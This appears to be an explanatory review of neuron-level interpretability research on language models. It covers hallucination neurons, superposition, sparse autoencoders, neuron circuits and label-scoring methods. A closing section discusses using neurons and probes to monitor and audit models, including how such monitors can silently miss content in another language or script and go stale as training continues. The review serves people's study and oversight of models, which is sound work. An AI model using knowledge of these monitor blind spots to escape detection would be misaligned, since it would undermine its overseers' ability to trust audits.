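A close correlate is a neuron whose activations have a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with those of the selected neuron. Nineteen of the 22 neurons had one. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten would share about six neurons. This is far more than chance would produce, but nearly four of the ten would still change with a different sample of questions.

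The fourth diagnostic tests whether the model uses the neurons, and its results are weaker than Cavus and colleagues suggest. They measured accuracy with the neurons set to zero, left at their normal values, and doubled, using 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Normal | Neurons at zero | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
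| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Setting the selected neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues call both effects significant and say that random neurons did not reproduce them. But their significance test compares the model with the selected neurons set to zero against the normal model, not against the model with random neurons set to zero. Setting random neurons to zero reduced accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma and raised it by 1.8 in MedGemma, where the change was twice as large as the one from the selected neurons. These figures do not establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

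It is also odd that removing the neurons lowered accuracy. If they caused hallucinations, removing them should have raised it. One possible explanation is that the scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that declined to answer more often would lose points. But doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, and Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the interventions damaged the models' general abilities.

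The fifth diagnostic gave a mixed result. In Gemma, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, when chance would give almost none. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the probes worked on each other's questions. The probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although it shared no neurons with the BioASQ probe. Several sets of neurons evidently carry information that helps predict false answers.

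Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons detect hallucination well but are not its only location in the model. Their best candidate for a neuron that does more than detect hallucination is neuron 4146 in layer 16, which the probes selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and again for BioASQ in MedGemma. They have not tested the effect of removing only that neuron.

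## Whether a single neuron is the right unit to label

In the hallucination re-test, probes built on different sets of neurons could predict false answers to the same questions. One explanation is that a model represents a concept as a pattern of activity across many neurons rather than in any single one. Each neuron would then take part in many concepts, and labelling it with one of them would be misleading even if it scored perfectly for that concept. Other researchers reply that neurons are good enough units, at least in some models and layers, and that the leading alternative also does poorly on the same controls.

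### Three concepts in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

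x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

Here x is the list of a layer's n activations, f_j is the direction for concept j, and a_j is how strongly that concept is present. The number of concepts, m, is much larger than n, but nearly all of the a_j are zero at any one time.

Two neurons, A and B, are enough to show how this could work (the numbers are invented):

| Text about | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
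|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sailing | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Cooking | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons A and B are both polysemantic, since A is active for chess and cooking and B is active for sailing and cooking. A later layer can still separate the three topics with weighted sums. A − B exceeds 0.5 only for chess, B − A only for sailing, and A + B − 1 only for cooking.

Concepts represented this way can interfere with each other. A text about a chess tournament on a yacht would give 1 and 1, the same as a text about cooking. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together, which is why the hypothesis requires most of the a_j to be zero. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so its directions can be much closer to perpendicular and interfere less.

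Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two neurons represented chess as (1, 1) and sailing as (1, −1), both would respond to both topics, even though there are no more concepts than neurons. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also point out that neurons may become polysemantic incidentally, and that even a network with random weights may have polysemantic neurons.

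### How a polysemantic neuron gets a high score

If every negative example in a chess concept set is about sailing, neuron A gets an AP and an AUROC of 1. Random negatives make the test only slightly better. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 of ordinary text is about chess, and that A is also active on 2% of the other passages because it also responds to cooking. For a balanced concept set with random negatives, the word-detector formulas from the section on confounds, with w = 0.02, give an AP of about 0.98 and an AUROC of 0.99.

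In ordinary text, the share of the neuron's activations that are about chess is

precision = r / (r + w(1 − r))

where r is the share of passages about chess. With r = 0.001, precision is about 5%, so 19 out of 20 activations would have nothing to do with chess. The neuron is the same in both cases. The concept set made chess 500 times more common than it is in ordinary text, and so made the neuron's other meaning look negligible.

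In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched for units that detect 1,500 two-word phrases. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP while keeping only a few features active at once. The neurons they selected had an average AUROC of 0.988. But when they looked up the passage of web text that activated each neuron most, the neuron was responding to the target phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features.

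Checking only the top passage is a harsh test, since a neuron could respond to every instance of a phrase and still respond more strongly to something else. But it is a fair test of the label, because someone who read "detects this phrase" and then looked at the neuron's strongest activations would almost never find the phrase there.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can tell a unit's activating texts apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came only from their strongest activations, but they did noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A label could therefore be right for a neuron's strongest activations and wrong for most of the others.

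### What sparse autoencoders offer instead

If concepts are directions, one can try to find the directions and label those. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this in two steps. An encoder turns the model's activations x into a much longer list of feature activations z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a function that sets weak features to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

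‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j

The first term penalises errors in the copy and the second penalises using many features or large ones. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate for one of the directions f_j. For the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations.

In the example with two neurons, an SAE could rebuild the cooking activations, (1, 1), from a chess feature and a sailing feature at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. If every feature direction has length 1, a single feature pointing at (1, 1) needs a strength of only about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours a separate cooking feature, and the chess feature can stay inactive when the text is about cooking. The SAE would still label the chess tournament on a yacht as cooking, because the activations are the same in both cases.

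*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its features on randomly selected pieces of text and concluded that their high interpretability scores did not come from testing mainly on top activations. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for using features rather than neurons in research on factual knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, SAE features scored about 1.3 times as high as the next best way of splitting activations into components on one measure, and about 2 times as high on the other. The comparison was with other combinations of neurons, so it doesn't show whether individual neurons would be adequate.

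Researchers cannot use SAEs to settle which units are right, because they choose how many features an SAE can have. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger SAEs may learn narrower, composite concepts instead of just adding concepts that smaller ones missed. A composite feature can reduce the number of active features, which training rewards, whether or not the model represents the combination as one concept.

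### Circuits made of neurons

The most direct defence of neurons comes from the search by Arora and colleagues for the units behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They measured how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one. They then kept a chosen set of units (a circuit), fixed all the others at their average values, and calculated

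faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with every unit averaged) / (score of the full model − score with every unit averaged)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. The researchers also ran the reverse test, replacing only the circuit's activations with their averages, which should destroy the preference if nothing important lies outside the circuit. They chose the units using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs.

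About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. With an older method of estimating each unit's contribution, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. A newer method removed this difference. Results for two Gemma 2 models were similar. So on this task, neuron circuits are about as compact as SAE circuits, and they don't require training an extra network.

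This is stronger evidence for neurons as a set of units than for labels on individual neurons. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units, and their sentences follow four fixed patterns. A neuron can have one clear function in such sentences and other functions elsewhere. The strongest neuron at the last word before the verb responds positively to the English pronoun "it" and negatively to various Russian nouns and pronouns. Its role in agreement makes sense, but "detects singular subjects" would be a poor description of everything it does.

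The choice of neurons also matters in their example about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, their method found 257 neurons with large contributions. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role. The other 234 neurons also contributed, but most of them have no such clear interpretation.

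### What the neuron AUROC tables measure

Arora and colleagues also published tables of AUROC scores for individual neurons. These scores rank examples by a neuron's estimated contribution to the answer, whereas expert-neuron scores rank them by its activation. A high score means that the neuron contributes to the answer mainly when the property is present. This is closer to evidence that the model uses the neuron, although the contributions are estimated rather than measured by intervention.

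| Property | Prompts | Best neuron for each value (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of a sum | 10,000 | 0.94 to 0.999 |
| Language of the prompt | 54 | 1.00 for all nine languages |
| Word whose opposite the model must give | 54 | 1.00 for all six words |
| Remainder after dividing a sum by 3, 7 or 9 | 10,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The last row is a control. Keeping track of the last digit is useful for addition in base 10, but keeping track of the remainder after dividing by 7 is not. The same search over the same neurons found almost nothing for these remainders, so it doesn't produce high scores for every property. This is a strong control because remainders after dividing by 7 are as regular as last digits.

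The language scores use much less data, with six prompts per language. An unrelated neuron would rank all six above the other 48 about once in 26 million times. The model has about 459,000 neurons, so chance can't explain the hundreds that Arora and colleagues found to encode language strongly. But the prompts in each language share their script and nearly all their wording. A neuron that contributes whenever the prompt contains Chinese characters and one that helps the model write Chinese would therefore both score 1.

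Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls the output language, even though many neurons can identify a language perfectly on a test. This agrees with the steering experiments on language neurons, where researchers had to force about 2,000 neurons at once.

The addition neurons show that a neuron's role in one task may have little to do with its label. An automatic system had already described every neuron in the model from the text that activates it. It described the neuron with an AUROC of 0.999 for sums ending in 1 in terms of the word "and" before lists. Its description of one of the neurons for sums ending in 7 was more helpful and mentioned years such as 2017 and 1797. Both neurons would be near-perfect experts on a concept set of addition problems, but labels based on that set would not tell a reader what the neurons do in most text.

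### Models with more specialised neurons

How polysemantic neurons are may depend on the model's design. Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many separate MLPs and a router sends each token to only a few of them. (These "experts" are whole MLPs, unrelated to expert neurons.) In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether this design makes neurons more specialised. They compared 12 models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, using sparse probes on 1 to 64 neurons. If a concept has its own neuron, a probe on that neuron should do almost as well as a probe on 64.

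In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly enough for a probe to detect a concept. In ordinary models, probes with one neuron were much less accurate and improved only when given more neurons. The number of parameters does not seem to explain the difference. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, had clearly more specialised neurons than the ordinary 7-billion-parameter OLMo. The effect was also larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. It was weakest in Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, and stronger in a Qwen3 model that uses about 6%.

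The study's design may exaggerate that trend. Herbst and colleagues trained probes on every expert in every layer, using only the tokens routed to that expert, and reported the best result for each concept. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept and held back a quarter for testing. If the router spread tokens evenly, each expert in Mixtral would have about 310 test tokens, but each expert in the Qwen3 model would have only about 75. Models with sparser routing tend to have more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens per expert, and both raise the best score that chance alone can produce. Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels would measure the size of this effect.

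The test covers only routed tokens, so the score excludes examples of the concept that the router sent elsewhere. A neuron could therefore score perfectly and still miss most examples of the concept. Some independent evidence still supports the result. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, neurons in a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model responded to the target phrase in 20.1% of their top passages, far more often than in ordinary models.

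*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026) uses small artificial networks with a single hidden layer to show that ordinary training can produce specialised neurons without a router. The inputs are lists of 60 numbers that fall into 25 clusters, and each network has to predict one number from each input by a rule that differs between clusters. A neuron counts as specialised if its input weights point almost entirely along the directions that matter for one cluster. A specialised neuron counts as monosemantic if more than half its total squared activation comes from inputs in that cluster.

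| Type of neuron | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialised (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44.3 | 95.6 |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 57.7 | 71.8 |
| Random weight directions | – | 0 | – |

Multiplying the last two columns shows that only about 10% of active ReLU neurons, and 36% to 42% of the other types, are both specialised and monosemantic. The setting also favours monosemantic neurons, because the networks have 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters and no neuron has to represent several concepts. The argument for superposition assumes instead that a model has far more concepts than neurons.

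In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same neurons appear in GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had close counterparts in the other models, and these usually had clear interpretations. What most of the other neurons respond to seems to depend heavily on the random start. A neuron's label can still be correct within its own model, but it is little guide to what any particular neuron in another model responds to.

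### SAE features under the same controls

Critics who want neurons to beat untrained models and random baselines should hold SAE features to the same standard. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score each feature, they had a language model use a description of the feature to recognise text that activates it. Bills and colleagues had scored GPT-4's explanations of neurons in much the same way, but had the language model predict activations instead.

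In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in larger models. In a further control, each occurrence of a word got a new random vector in place of its usual one. Scores were then close to chance, so the test is not simply too easy.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, but in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. One feature from an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe and recognise, so it scores well even though the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores can't distinguish such features from others.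 They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find only features of this kind.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs themselves, first by checking whether they could recover known directions from artificial activations. The activations were made from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Evidently, an SAE can reproduce activations well using mostly the wrong features.

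They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, each feature's decoder direction was random. In another, the encoder was random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature.

| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature for a concept | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
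| Success at editing one fact and no others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The first row is for one type of SAE and the other two are for another.)

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a third version, which came close to the fully trained SAE on every test, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing. It is the weakest baseline of the three because its features could still learn a good deal. Its directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more, which allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 to any target perpendicular to its starting point.

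The stricter versions in the table fall behind on reproduction and editing, but hardly at all on finding the best single feature for a concept, the test that most resembles a search for expert neurons. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of features will line up with any concept by chance. Unlike a match due to a lucky sample of sentences, this kind of match would not be exposed by scoring on new sentences, because a random direction that points partly towards a concept will keep detecting it in new text. Random dimensions of attention heads also scored well above 0.5 on held-out prompts, probably for a similar reason.

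### When the feature is a neuron

SAEs have shown little advantage in comparisons on detecting concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested probes on SAE features across more than 100 datasets and found that they did not improve on traditional probes and were not robust when the test text differed from the training text. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons, keeping only the most active neurons for each token. Across eight transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neurons matched or beat transcoder features in every model. Transcoders did consistently better only on tasks involving two-word phrases.

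One reason for the similar results is that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both matched those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Neuron features were a minority in each transcoder, but they accounted for about half of all feature activations in the later layers. They were much rarer in early layers, so neurons may be better units later in a model than at the start.

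Neuron features were also far more reproducible than other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. In a transcoder with about 256,000 features, 14,200 were neuron features, and 12,600 of those (89%) had a close match in the other run. Only about 3% of the remaining features did. Some of this gap is expected, because both transcoders were trained to reproduce the same MLP and could recover the same neurons. But if the other features were equally real parts of the model, more than 3% of them should have appeared in both runs.

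In Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as the neuron it matched. The transcoder had in effect kept the neuron and raised its cut-off, which fits the finding that a neuron's strongest activations are its most consistent. The features that matched no neuron included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented, but it is still unclear whether or how the model uses them.

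## What checks a neuron label needs

Researchers usually support a published neuron label with a single score, but the criticisms of these labels imply that each one needs several checks. The choice of score is a sensible first check, because some popular scores hardly change when the label is wrong.

### Scores that miss a wrong label

To find an expert neuron, researchers start with a concept and look for the neuron that fits it best. Labeling a neuron is the reverse, since the researcher looks for the concept that best fits a given neuron, and a score can suit one task better than the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares the scores from 19 earlier studies by putting them into one framework. A researcher runs the model on a set of inputs and records two lists, one of the neuron's activation on each input and one of whether the label fits that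 input. Every score is calculated from these two lists.

Their example is a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The right label is "pet". "Dog" is too narrow, but it gets a perfect score if the researcher only measures the share of dog pictures that activate the neuron. "Animal" is too broad, but it gets a perfect score if the researcher only measures the share of activating pictures that show an animal.

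In the chess example, these shares were called recall and precision, respectively. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.

They propose two tests for any score:

- The **missing-labels test** deletes half of the positive labels at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The **extra-labels test** marks random other inputs as positive until there are twice as many positives, which imitates a label that is too broad.

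Both changes make a correct label worse, so a reliable score should fall. The tests cover real neurons and simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests.

Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 100 passages about chess in a set of 10,000. The share of chess passages that activate it, which Oikarinen and colleagues call precision, is 100/100, or 1. If half of the chess labels are deleted at random, the 50 passages still labelled all activate the neuron, so the score is still 1. An imperfect neuron's score also stays the same on average, because random deletion shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. This score therefore doesn't show when a label covers only half of what the neuron responds to.

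AUROC is almost as insensitive when the concept is rare. After the deletion, 50 of the 9,950 supposed negatives activate the neuron, so AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.9975, while AP falls from 1 to about 0.5.

The table uses the names from the chess example. The middle columns show the percentage of real neurons whose score fell, averaged over eight combinations of model and data. The last column shows how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for neurons whose function is known. A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.

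| Score | Fell with missing labels (%) | Fell with extra labels (%) | Finding known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 0.81 |
| AP | 99.2 | 95.6 | 0.69 |
| AUROC | 52.8 | 100.0 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 0.72 |
| Recall | 45.7 | 99.8 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 98.7 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half the inputs from top activations | 87.8 | 60.3 | 0.66 |

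Correlation and F1 pass, as do three scores not in the table, including a version of AP in which the label predicts the neuron's activity. AUROC did even worse on language models than on average. When labels were missing, it fell for only 34% of the output units tested in GPT-2 Small and 29% in GPT-2 XL.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the usual average precision (AP) borderline. It failed only in simulations where half of the inputs were positive. In that case, doubling the positives leaves almost no negatives, so AP stays close to 1 for any neuron. Many concept sets are also about half positive.

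AP was also much worse than correlation at finding known labels. One likely reason is that its chance level depends on how common the concept is, which makes scores for broad and narrow labels hard to compare. This is less of a problem in a search for expert neurons, where every neuron is scored on the same concept set. The neurons with known labels were mostly output neurons in image classifiers, so the scoring methods may rank differently for neurons inside a language model.

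### Labels that fit only the strongest activations

Studies have often shown human raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most. This measures precision alone, so for a neuron that responds to pets, the label "animal" would score as well as "pet". In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the correlation between label and activation over all 50,000 images in a test set.

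Paying three raters to check every image would have cost about $600 per label. The researchers therefore favoured images that strongly activated the neuron or that an image model rated as likely to fit the label, then weighted the answers to correct for this bias. This took about 30 times fewer ratings than a random sample. Raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. For a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 images, false positives would then outnumber real examples by more than 100 to 1. Combining each rating with the image model's estimate reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two changes cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

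The researchers tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two vision models. Even the best method's labels had an average correlation with neuron activations of only 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the model and how the researchers combined the ratings. A correlation of 0.2 means the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Rating errors probably lowered these figures. Newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attribute partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest activations.

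Automatic scoring can also give high scores to a method that doesn't use the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined tests in which a language model reads a description of an SAE feature and judges whether the marked words in a snippet fit it. In 91% of the activating snippets for 500 features, the strongest activation was on the middle token. A rule that accepted every snippet with a marked middle token, without using the description, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct where the marks were, and the rule's balanced accuracy drops to 0.880 if the marks in the negative snippets were placed at random.

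The same problem affects the scores for GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The published data list each neuron's five top excerpts first. For 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity throughout those five excerpts correlated with the real activations at 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token shortcut. But if a rule that doesn't use the label can match a score, the score is weak evidence for the label. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule alongside the score, and checking that the score drops sharply when the descriptions are shuffled. One scoring model passed this check on snippets cut from ordinary text at random points, with a correlation of 0.331 for the real descriptions and 0.013 for shuffled ones.

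Trying many labels on one neuron also creates the same risk of lucky scores as trying many neurons on one concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived limits on this error. For C candidate labels and n inputs, of which a share ρ fit each label, every measured AUROC is within

√( ln(2C/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

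of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.15 if half of the inputs fit each label. If only 1% fit, it is 0.73, which guarantees nothing useful. Actual errors are usually smaller, because the formula covers the worst case.

Yan and colleagues also suggest publishing a set of labels for each neuron instead of a single label. They repeated the labelling on 100 resampled sets of images, then added labels to the set in order of frequency until it covered 95 of the 100 results. A reader who sees four candidate labels for a neuron will probably trust each one less, which is appropriate if there isn't enough data to choose between them.

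### Calibrated concept profiles

A neuron's score also depends on the texts that a researcher happens to choose. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, makes this choice explicit and measures how much it matters. The study covers 188 elements of the programming language Python, such as the "for" loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model with 147,456 MLP neurons. The procedure for the "for" loop is:

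1. Generate 720 prompts that contain a "for" loop (set A). Variable names, nesting and nearby code vary at rates measured in 253,398 public Python files, and the generator logs every choice.
2. Generate 720 prompts that contain the word "for" outside a loop, for example in a comment (set B). The surrounding code should have the same mix of other elements as in set A.
3. Generate ordinary code (set C) and measure each neuron's usual mean and spread there, separately for different kinds of token and different positions in the prompt.
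4. Record each neuron's activation at the word "for" in sets A and B, in units of its usual spread. Subtract its average over set B from its average over set A.
5. Repeat with a second, independently generated batch of prompts. The distance between the two results is the unit of noise.
6. Shuffle the A and B labels, and separately compare two halves of the same set. Go no further unless the real result is larger than 95% of the results from each of these controls.
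7. Repeat the measurement on an untrained copy of the model.

For example, suppose a neuron's usual spread is 0.5, and it averages 1.9 on loops and 0.9 on the word "for" elsewhere. Its value is (1.9 − 0.9)/0.5 = 2, which means its average is two spreads higher on loops than on the word alone. The concept profile is the list of these values for all 147,456 neurons. Set B serves a similar purpose to the control tasks for probes, because it removes whatever the word itself can explain.

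The profiles for all 31 elements with the necessary data passed both controls in step 6 and were at least six times the 95% threshold. The two batches of prompts gave nearly identical profiles, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. In untrained copies of the model, the similarity was about 0.71 and the response was roughly a tenth as large.

Wilam then selected the 7,373 neurons (5%) with the largest values for each element. List comprehensions and "for" loops both use the word "for", but their sets shared only about a quarter of their neurons. Chance would give 5%, and the two batches for the loop shared 87%. The word alone therefore can't explain which neurons respond.

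Removing these neurons also harmed the model's predictions. For 16 elements, Python's grammar fixes a later token, so Wilam could measure how removal affected the model's prediction of that token. Removing the selected neurons raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random sets of the same size. For 8 of the 16 elements, removing the selected set did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets. This is evidence about sets of thousands of neurons, and Wilam explicitly does not claim that individual neurons are concepts.

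Several other checks revealed problems:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the word one consistent token? | No for 19 of 188 elements, which Wilam excluded from the main results |
| Does the mix of prompts matter? | Changing it moved the profile by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Do sets A and B have similar surrounding code? | No for all eight elements checked; correcting this moved the profile by 2.95 units for "for" and 5.50 for "with" |
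| Does prompt length matter? | More than 5% of neurons were sensitive to it for eight elements, and 55% for "with" |
| Are the error margins wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 elements |

The most important result for neuron labels is that changing how often different contexts appeared moved the profile more than twice as far as generating new prompts did. A label therefore describes a neuron's behaviour on a particular population of texts, and anyone who publishes one should say which population. The noise unit is also too small, because both batches share the same eight basic templates for each element.

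Wilam did not test how well generated prompts represent real code, or how closely public Python resembles the model's training data. The study covers one model, short prompts and one position in each prompt. The method could be adapted to ordinary language, but set B would be harder to build, because researchers would have to decide when each word counts as outside its role.

### One neuron through the checks

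As an example with invented numbers, suppose we want to check a neuron labeled as a chess detector. A search over 400,000 neurons, using 200 sentences about chess and 200 others, ranks it first with an average precision of 0.93.

To rule out luck, the researcher first repeats the search 999 times with shuffled labels. The best neuron never scores above 0.66 in any of these searches, so p = 0.001. On 400 new sentences from the same source, the chess neuron scores 0.91. The researcher can now say that the neuron separates chess sentences from others in this kind of concept set, but cannot say why.

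Next comes the most obvious confound. Most of the chess sentences name a piece, and hardly any of the others do. The researcher collects 50 new sentences of each of four types and calculates the AUROC for each pairing:

| Chess sentences | Other sentences | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Name a piece | Name no piece | 0.95 |
| Name a piece | Name a piece | 0.86 |
| Name no piece | Name no piece | 0.86 |
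| Name no piece | Name a piece | 0.69 |

The last three scores are far too high for a neuron that detects only the names of pieces. The researcher can therefore conclude that the neuron responds both to the names and to something else about chess. Sentence length and other suspected confounds need their own tests.

The neuron may still respond to many things besides chess. To check, the researcher runs it on 100,000 passages of ordinary text, of which 100 are about chess. A cut-off that catches 60 of the chess passages also catches about 3,000 of the others (3%). Only 2% of the passages above the cut-off are therefore about chess, and the rest have no common theme. F1 is 0.04 here, though the same cut-off would give 0.74 on a set with equal numbers of chess and other passages. The label "responds only to chess" is false, but "more active on chess than on most other text" is fair.

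To find out whether the model uses the neuron, the researcher fixes it at its average activation. The loss rises by 0.004 nats on chess passages and by 0.0003 on others. The researcher does the same to 99 random neurons from the same layer with similar activations, and none raises the loss on chess by more than 0.001, so p = 0.01. These results make it reasonable to say that the model uses this neuron when it processes text about chess, though the effect is small.

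The remaining claim is that the model represents chess only in this neuron. The researcher finds 40 other neurons with an AP above 0.9. A probe on the whole layer identifies chess sentences with 97% accuracy, whether or not its input includes the neuron. When the researcher resamples the sentences and repeats the search 100 times, the neuron ranks first in only 35 of the searches. The claim fails, as it did for the hallucination neurons that Cavus and colleagues tested with five diagnostics.

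### Monitoring and auditing a model

A neuron can be useful for monitoring a model even if the model also represents the concept elsewhere. Cavus and colleagues propose their five diagnostics as a minimum standard for claims about where a model represents something, and they distinguish these from claims that it can be detected. If the goal is only to flag false answers, it matters little that a different sample of questions would have picked different neurons. There is also no reason to rely on a single neuron when a probe on many neurons works better.

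A monitor needs to be tested in the conditions where people will use it. In ordinary text, only about one in 50 passages that the chess neuron flags would be about chess. A detector can also fail on a new source of text, as most of the neurons for internet records did.

A change of language can have the same effect. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested automatic labels for SAE features in Gemma 3 27B. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of its translation, and whose labels described the content, then checked them on Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets.

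The features missed the same meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin script, although the text was otherwise identical. Karne notes that the fourfold figure is an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that worked on the original English sentences. The comparison between alphabets does not have this problem. The labels did not indicate either failure, so an auditor who relied on a feature labelled "violent content" could miss violent content in Serbian without knowing it.

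Audits often require stronger claims than monitoring does. An inactive "deception" neuron is evidence against deception only if deception reliably activates that neuron. An auditor who wants to remove a behaviour by switching off neurons also needs evidence that the model uses those neurons to produce the behaviour and that no others can take over.

Labels can also go out of date as training continues. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, tracked the neurons for 169 Python elements in OpenCoder-1.5B over two trillion tokens of training. For the 16 elements where grammar determines a later token, the model's predictions of that token stopped improving within the first 4% of training. But the set of neurons that represented each element was still changing at the end of training.

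By then, Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens from that of removing random ones, although removing the current set still did clear damage. These results come from one model's initial training, and fine-tuning may change the neurons less. But they show that a model's behaviour can stay stable while the neurons behind it change, so an auditor should test labels again on each new version of a model.
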